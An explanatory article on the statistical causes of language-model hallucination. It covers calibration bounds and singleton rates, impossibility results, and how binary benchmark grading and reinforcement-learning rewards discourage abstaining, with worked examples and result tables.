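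Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. They argue that a model can't solve problems like the prime and flight questions in the single step it takes to produce that word, so it will sometimes commit to a wrong answer. ChatGPT was right on 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 17 per cent. These scores are hard to interpret, because every question in a set had the same correct answer and a model that favoured the other answer would do very badly.

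The researchers also took the false claims out of the explanations and asked the same model about them separately. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 87 per cent. A general tendency to say "no" could produce this pattern for prime numbers, but not for senators or flights, where the original mistake was to say "yes". In these cases the model could judge the supporting claim correctly, so a gap in knowledge doesn't explain why it made that claim.

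The two-box game suggests one reason. A person who writes that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor first. After the model answers "No", the likely continuation is therefore a factor, even though the model never looked for one. Zhang and colleagues give a more general explanation, that training teaches models to stay consistent with the preceding text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to false statements in the context strengthening associations between pieces of text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

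Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors about senators and reduced errors to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning nearly always included a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem before answering by default, so they should be less likely to commit to an answer with their first word, but they could still build on a false step.

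### A program in the expert's place

Developers already use nonhuman teachers that see more than the learner. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's input includes extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods, describes earlier work proving that a student can learn poor behavior when its teacher acts on information the student can't get. The review also finds that the harm depends on the kind of information. The riskiest kind presupposes the solution, as the location of the prize does.

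A program could play the expert in the two-box game. It would place the prize at random, open the correct box and print a line such as "box 1, prize". A model could then be trained on millions of these lines, which would contain no human writing and no errors. When the model played the game itself, it should print "prize" every time and be wrong about half the time.

The experimenter could then train a second model on the same games with the prize's location added to its input. If the information gap causes the false statements, this model should make almost none. The experimenter could train a third model on games in which the expert prints "unknown" whenever the learner's input omits the location, much as Kang and colleagues relabelled their unfamiliar examples. That model should abstain when the location is missing. If it still named a box, the information gap couldn't be the whole explanation.

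## Why a model trained on error-free data still makes false statements

In the two-box game, the learner makes false statements because it copies an expert who can see something it can't. A simpler problem is that most training data leave out facts, such as some people's birthdays. Even if every date in the data is correct, a model may still invent the missing ones.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models which predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions such as error-free training data. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain, in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and its 2026 *Nature* version. Their proof is the main theoretical support for the statistical account. It compares producing true statements with the easier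 task of recognising them.

### Recognising valid statements

Kalai and colleagues call the easier task Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a plausible statement and labels it valid or an error. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training data, which by assumption contains only valid statements. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be chosen. In their birthday example, the valid half includes correct dates, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", and abstentions, such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday", which count as valid. The error half consists of wrong dates.

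Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. We label a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold, and an error otherwise. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then says that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a statement the model produces is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid test statements that the model labels wrongly;
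- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors;
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, add up the probability the model gives them, and do the same with their probability in the training source. δ is the difference between the two totals, ignoring its sign.

Suppose the only question is one stranger's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7 per cent.

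The theorem gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, and the minimum is much less informative for a badly calibrated model. If the model always answers "15 June" and the date is wrong, δ is 1 and the minimum falls to zero, even though every answer is false.

### Why the formula holds

The proof splits all the statements at the threshold and counts the errors on each side.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it labels valid. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each of these statements has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model gives each one a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it produces these falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

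Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements labelled as errors. Suppose these statements make up 30 per cent of the training source. They are then 15 per cent of the test, and doubling that gives 30 per cent. A well-calibrated model also puts 30 per cent of its own probability below the threshold, to within δ. Very little of this can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. Adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the formula.

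The argument needs only a model that assigns probabilities and a training source with no errors in it.

### Why training keeps δ small

Developers train base models by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text, where the probability is the one the model gives to each token. This loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs in the data.

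To see how this limits δ, imagine a dial, s, that multiplies the probability of every statement above the threshold. After each turn of the dial, we rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Let m be the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold, and t their total probability in the training source. Apart from a constant, the loss is

loss(s) = log(s × m + 1 − m) − t × log(s)

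At s = 1, where the dial leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this curve is m − t, and δ is the absolute value of that slope. If the model gives these statements 70 per cent of its probability but they make up 60 per cent of the source, the slope is 0.1, so turning the dial down slightly would reduce the loss. When a model is at a minimum of the loss, no small turn of the dial can reduce the loss further, so δ is 0.

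This reasoning assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it. It also concerns the loss on the whole source, whereas developers train on a finite sample. A model that memorised an error-free sample and recited it at random would never make a false statement, but its δ would be large because it would give no probability to true statements outside the sample. Kalai and colleagues exclude this model because it doesn't approximate the distribution the text came from, which is the basic goal of pretraining. GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning suggests that real base models come closer to that goal, at least on multiple-choice questions.

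### Facts that appear only once

The general formula is useful only if we can estimate err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues do this for arbitrary facts. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, independently of the answers to other questions. The response in the training data is the correct answer with some probability α, which can differ between questions, and is otherwise "I don't know".

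A learner can memorise the answers it has seen. Its output on other questions can't depend on the correct answers, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training without changing the result, as Kalai and colleagues do in the supplement to the *Nature* article. However the learner labels the possible answers to these questions, it will on average get half of this part of the Is-It-Valid test wrong. Doubling that error rate gives 1 for these questions, so the overall error rate is roughly the probability that the next example from the source answers a question the learner has never seen answered. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

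Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing estimated it as the share of examples that have appeared exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people mentioned only once, the next statement has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone new. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a large text collection, but a little-known person's may appear only in an obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is Turing's estimate calculated without counting abstentions.

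With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent, any learner's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The same proof describes a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99 per cent, satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per question, 100 million training examples and δ = 0. The lower bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18. The upper bound is 0.20 − 0.0005 + 0.0013, or about 0.20. The error rate of the calibrated learner in the proof must therefore lie between 18 and 20 per cent. With less data, the bounds are much further apart:

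| Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A lower bound of −0.71 is uninformative, since no error rate can be negative. The bound is negative because the allowance for bad luck in sampling is larger than the singleton rate. A model trained on 10,000 examples could still make false statements.

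These error rates apply to questions drawn with the same frequencies as the training data, in which famous people come up often. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more false answers. Kalai and colleagues likewise expect higher error rates when users' questions differ from those in training.

The learner that achieves the upper bound repeats every answer it has memorised. For a question it has never seen answered, it abstains at the same rate as in the training data for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. It makes up answers because a calibrated learner has to match the training data's rate of answering, even for questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

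### Simulations with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They changed how often records repeated to vary the share that appeared only once from 0 to 100 per cent.

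The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It stayed well below the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration rose too. But a bigram model can also produce a false record by joining the director of one film to the genre of another. Data with more repetition contain fewer distinct records to mix up, so missing facts may not account for the whole increase.

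Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models less calibrated by counting the word pairs in a small part of the training data one extra time. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 records, about 6 per cent, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest when many records appeared only once. It disappeared when they did the same for every record, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

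They repeated the experiment with four small neural language models fine-tuned on invented biographies. Giving 5 per cent of the examples ten times the weight late in training reduced T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40 per cent. But late weighting made GPT-2 models, which write from left to right as ChatGPT does, hallucinate more. Early weighting reduced their hallucination rate by 8 to 10 per cent.

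This is good evidence that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, but the technique is less promising as a remedy. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can improve on that measure by writing more often about people it remembers well, which doesn't help a user who asks for a particular stranger's birthday. When they prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its error rate stayed close to its level before the change, while an unmodified model's error rate kept falling slowly. They also warn that giving some facts extra weight could make a model bring them up too often. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so it isn't a fully independent check on their theory.

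### How human habits enter the argument

The proof does not assume that the training data is human text, so it also applies to the table of a million serial numbers, each paired with a random four-digit number. Suppose a model trains on a million rows drawn at random from the table, with repeats allowed. About 37 per cent of the draws will be rows that came up only once. Each row has 9,999 possible wrong answers, so a calibrated model should print a false number on at least 25 per cent of new draws. The calibrated learner in the proof would do so on at most 38 per cent.

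In the proof, α represents the human habit of answering. It is the probability that a response in the training data gives an answer instead of abstaining. If the learner has never seen a particular birthday question answered, it gives a false date with probability α × 364/365. This is 99.7 per cent if all responses in the training data give an answer, about 50 per cent if half do, and about 10 per cent if one in ten does.

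People's reluctance to write "I don't know" makes confabulation more common, as the human-text account holds. But confabulation doesn't depend on this reluctance, because a program that fills in every row of a table has the same effect. Writers also influence the singleton rate by mentioning some facts more often than others, but a program could produce the same pattern by drawing some rows more often.

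Which questions the source abstains on matters more than how often it abstains. If it abstained on exactly the questions whose answers never appear in the learner's training data, the learner could abstain on them too and remain calibrated. But a writer who knows a friend's birthday can't tell whether it will appear elsewhere in a future model's training data. The Classical Chinese model had a similar problem, since its training text contained many admissions of ignorance that were unrelated to what the model had learned.

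The theorem sorts responses into valid statements, errors and abstentions, regardless of how certain they sound, so it doesn't explain why a model makes false statements in an assertive tone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker can signal uncertainty in ways other than abstaining, such as hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They note that an exact hedge can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Their proof concerns which date a model gives, if any. A model that usually adds "I'm not sure" to its guesses would need a different explanation from one that never does, even if both give the same dates.

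The theorem also covers only facts that follow no learnable rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example. No rule yields that date, so a model has to learn it from examples. For systematic facts, such as the sum of 17 and 38, a model that has learned the rule can be right about cases it has never seen, so the singleton rate doesn't indicate how often it will be wrong.

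### Errors about facts that appear many times

The *Nature* article concedes that models are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though references often appear repeatedly in training data. The singleton rate therefore fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, which the article attributes instead to poor model fit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum.

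A model fits poorly if it can't represent the pattern in its data, or if it can but training hasn't found the pattern. In the first case, we can replace err_iiv in the formula with the smallest Is-It-Valid error that any model of that type could achieve. More data won't bring the error rate below the resulting bound.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" and "his" the same probabilities in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it will be wrong half the time, however often the sentences appear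 in its training data. Models that take the earlier words into account don't have this limitation. A modern example of poor fit is that DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in its own name.

Poor fit is a plausible cause of invented references, because a neural network doesn't store titles as exactly as a database does. But it is easy to blame poor fit after the fact, whenever a model gets a frequent fact wrong. To test the explanation for references, a researcher would need to measure how often each one appears in the training data and how well the model recalls it, and then predict which ones it will invent.

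Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, provide more evidence that models make errors even when they aren't missing the facts. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. They tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. In a version that used only the names, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

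Hu and colleagues think that a frequent association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh the detail that decides the question. They found similar errors in everyday choices, where many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which leaves the car behind. That advice is bad but not clearly a hallucination. The scientist questions are also forced choices, so they don't show what the models would do if they could abstain. Still, the results make it unlikely that missing facts explain every false answer. The proposed cause is also statistical, since a program could generate a table of invented facts with an equally lopsided association.

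The answers to some questions are also too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a securely encrypted message. A model can't do this in a reasonable time, but "I don't know" would be a valid response.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a claim only about calibrated models, though its title is easy to misread as covering all language models. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do make the broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a ground truth that a computer could calculate. They use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will be wrong about something.

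Arguments of this kind usually use diagonalisation. If we number all possible models, we can define a ground truth whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The argument doesn't depend on missing data, human text or calibration.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums like 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything else. Their theorem does not rule this out because the system is badly calibrated as a model of text. It abstains on nearly everything, while the source usually gives an answer, so δ is large.

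The two sides disagree partly because they use different definitions. If every mismatch with the correct answer is a hallucination, then "I don't know" counts as one whenever an answer exists, but it doesn't count if a hallucination has to be a plausible falsehood. The second definition is closer to what people complain about, since nobody would say an assistant hallucinated when it admitted it didn't know a stranger's birthday.

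The diagonal argument proves that a model must make at least one error, but it doesn't establish how often the model will be wrong or whether a user would ever encounter an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection, and its subtitle says that this kind of inevitability can't explain practical problems with language models. The singleton bound is more useful here because it gives an error rate, predicting frequent errors about obscure people's birthdays and few about Einstein's.

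But that rate applies to base models. Post-training can move a model away from the cross-entropy objective, and the proof doesn't guarantee that δ stays small when it does. The assistants that invented meanings for PGGB had all been through post-training, so the theorem alone can explain why their base models tended to guess, but not why the assistants still did. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tendency survives because tests give no credit for abstaining.

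### Avoiding errors by saying less

The database-and-calculator system shows that a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what else such a model has to give up. They use Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no questions or prompts. The world is a source of documents chosen at random from many possible sources, and a statement is a fact if the chosen source can produce it. Facts are rare among plausible statements, and given the training data, every statement outside it is equally likely to be a fact. Kalai and Vempala proved that under these assumptions the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass minus the model's miscalibration, apart from small corrections.

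Under these basic assumptions, one of the corrections to the bound grows with the size of the training set. With enough data, the bound becomes uninformative and does not rule out that more data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed this correction by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements. Das and Srivastava reached a similar conclusion without that assumption.

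Innovation is the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. If the data contain no errors, any hallucination has to be a new statement, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. It has also been proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. More training data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. In this setting, giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops saying anything new.

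The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce many true sums it has never seen. The result also concerns spontaneous statements. An assistant can still express something it has learned in new words, and only has to avoid making new claims about arbitrary facts.

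Another line of research studies the same trade-off without assuming a probability distribution over facts. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan consider a learner that sees strings from an unknown language, where a language is a set of strings. The learner receives only correct examples, and nobody tells it when it makes a mistake. Gold showed in 1967 that such a learner can't, in general, work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is correct. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), this holds whenever the possible languages can be put in a numbered list.

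The learner can succeed by being cautious, even though this seems to contradict the idea that new statements bring errors. Suppose the unknown language is all even numbers, all multiples of 4 or all multiples of 8, and the learner has seen 8, 16 and 24. It can safely produce 32 and 40, which belong to all three. If the language is all even numbers, the learner will leave out 10 and 12 for now. Producing 10 would make its output more varied, but would be an error if the language is all multiples of 4 or all multiples of 8.

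In this small example, more data could settle the question, because seeing 10 would rule out two of the possibilities. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) studied cases where the problem remains. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (mode collapse).

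*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* lets a learner produce false output forever, as long as it doesn't do so too often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had allowed only a finite number of errors. Under the looser rule, a learner can succeed on some collections of languages where success was impossible under the original one.

These results help explain why a memorising model or a very cautious one isn't satisfactory, even though neither makes false statements. People want an assistant to write new sentences, combine ideas and answer new questions. But covering more possible answers is of little use for arbitrary facts. A model that invents a different birthday each time covers more answers than one that says "I don't know", and may occasionally be right, but it doesn't help someone who needs the date. The best policy would be to generalise where the data contain a pattern and abstain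 where they don't, which requires the model to tell the two cases apart.

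## Scoring rules that reward a guess over "I don't know"

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so even a model that can tell which facts it lacks will score lower if it admits this than if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to train assistants to abstain.

### Why guessing pays when errors cost nothing

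Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes. The list of possible answers is finite and includes at least one right answer, so it would be inconsistent to give every answer a probability of zero. At least one answer therefore has an expected score above zero, which is the score for abstaining. They add in the preprint that this also applies to models that can search the web, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

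The proof assumes that the right answer isn't an abstention. A few tests are designed to break this assumption. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the answer scored as correct is that nobody can tell.

### Charging for errors

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if its expected score is above zero:

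p × 1 − (1 − p) × L > 0

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. To get the highest expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain otherwise. The table gives the expected score for an answer at three levels of certainty.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
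| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint, because a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of two-thirds. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1/364 of a point, guessing a stranger's birthday scores worse on average than answering "I don't know".

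An examiner can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a correct answer, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among the human exams that have penalised wrong answers or given equivalent credit for blanks.

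Even a small penalty can change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Santa Anna was vice president. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
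|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 of a point. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave many more answers, but only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been sensible, yet under binary grading they put it behind o4-mini.

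### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks behind four influential public rankings of models. Nine of the ten marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, for example, are multiple-choice tests with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench tests models on 2,294 real software problems, and a model that reports it can't fix a problem gets the same score as a model that submits a faulty repair.

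The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues also warn that language models used as graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics, which raises the expected score for bluffing above what the formula above implies.

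Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some have little to do with factual knowledge. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. But the researchers chose the benchmarks for their influence, which matters more to an argument about incentives than their number. Google and OpenAI have both published their models' results on several of them.

Several hallucination benchmarks already exist, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding another would be an easy solution. They compare hallucination with a model's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly". One test could discourage that habit, because dropping the word has little effect on the model's other scores. But abstaining lowers the score on every test that uses binary grading, so a good result on one hallucination test may not make up for the losses elsewhere.

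### A check that reduces both errors and accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026 to see how scoring affects the case for a method that reduces hallucination. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the researchers kept the first answer, and if not, they replaced it with "I don't know".

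They report accuracy and a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The share of wrong answers is therefore accuracy minus the net score, and the rest of the questions got no answer. The figures below are calculated this way and could be off by a point or so because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
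|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The second, third and fourth columns show how often these models hallucinated on hard factual questions with no mention of scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4, because it declined to answer a third of the questions. These rates apply only to SimpleQA, not to ordinary use, and Kalai and colleagues say the experiment isn't a controlled comparison of the four models.

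The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other three models. It also removed some right answers, so accuracy fell for all four. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the check, but one who deducted a full point for each error would adopt it for every model. Based on the table, the check seems to become worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro at a penalty of about half a point.

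### Telling the model how it will be graded

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in machine learning, but developers have usually applied them without mentioning them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question comes with its scoring rule. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without a stated rule, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others, but a single model that is given the rule could do best under all of them.

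They repeated the SimpleQA experiment with an open rubric. To represent a penalty of 1 per error, they told the models that an abstention would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive. The table gives net scores, in which an abstention counts as 0 and an error as −1.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
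| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every score whether or not the researchers stated the rule, so the penalty itself makes the check worth adopting. Stating the rule raised the scores of all four models even without the check, and it helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as the check did.

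Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves scores under an open rubric with no penalty for errors. But in that case they used a different check, which asks the model to pick the better of its two answers and never abstains. The small gains, such as 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, therefore don't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right, although it should have answered only when it was more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

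Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, because people rarely tell an assistant how certain it should be before answering. A model could therefore do well on tests that state the rule by being careful only when a prompt mentions scoring, and still guess in ordinary conversation. The right penalty also depends on the question. A made-up acronym is less harmful than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and a test that leaves the penalty unstated could measure whether a model recognises the difference.

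The categories "correct", "incorrect" and "abstaining" also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 15 June". If a grader checks only the date, this answer scores the same as a plain "15 June". Binary grading therefore rewards guessing but does not necessarily reward stating the guess as fact, so it explains false answers better than it explains their assertive tone.

### Do test scores affect training?

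In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But they argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, and that these choices favour guessing.

The SimpleQA experiment shows that the check would lower a model's accuracy, but not that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason. There is also some evidence that developers don't simply maximise accuracy. In figures that OpenAI published in 2025, the newer GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini (22 per cent against 24), but its error rate was 26 per cent against 75. OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts errors.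 Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, so accuracy tests may have slowed progress but haven't prevented it.

### Changing the reward during training

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test, because it uses the score to change the model. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A program compared each final answer with the solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply received a reward of 0.

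The models abstained less often after training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions in a set of mathematical word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. No person judged the answers during this training, so a human preference for confident replies can't explain the change.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. Another model created these by altering existing problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so it has no single solution. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18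 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixed set answered "I don't know".

The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after the two kinds of training.

| Model | Mathematics, standard | Mathematics, mixed | Factual, standard | Factual, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
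| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems usually fell by 5 points or less, although the largest fall was 10 points, on a set of only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell further, and Llama's average dropped from about 36 to 25 per cent.

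The factual test does not establish that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, although Shi and colleagues take the results as a sign that they did. All the factual questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would therefore have scored 100 per cent. A manual check of a sample of the training problems also found that about 13 per cent of the alterations had failed.

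The experiment also doesn't test the threshold rule, because it never penalizes wrong answers. Suppose a model thinks a problem has probability u of being unanswerable and its best answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is u for declining and p for answering, so it should answer when p is greater than u. In the standard training set, u is zero and declining never earns a reward. In the mixed set, declining is the better choice when a problem looks faulty. But if the model knows that a problem has a solution and can't find it, u is still zero and guessing is still the best choice. The same applies to a question about a stranger's birthday, which has an answer the model doesn't know.

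For those questions, the reward has to be lower for a wrong answer than for an abstention. The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that models respond to changes in the reward for abstaining. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce refusals. In Becker and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, refusals rose slightly during that stage.

A different approach is to have the model state a probability, q, with its answer and to score that number as well. The Brier score, which forecasters have long used, deducts (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected deduction is

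p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

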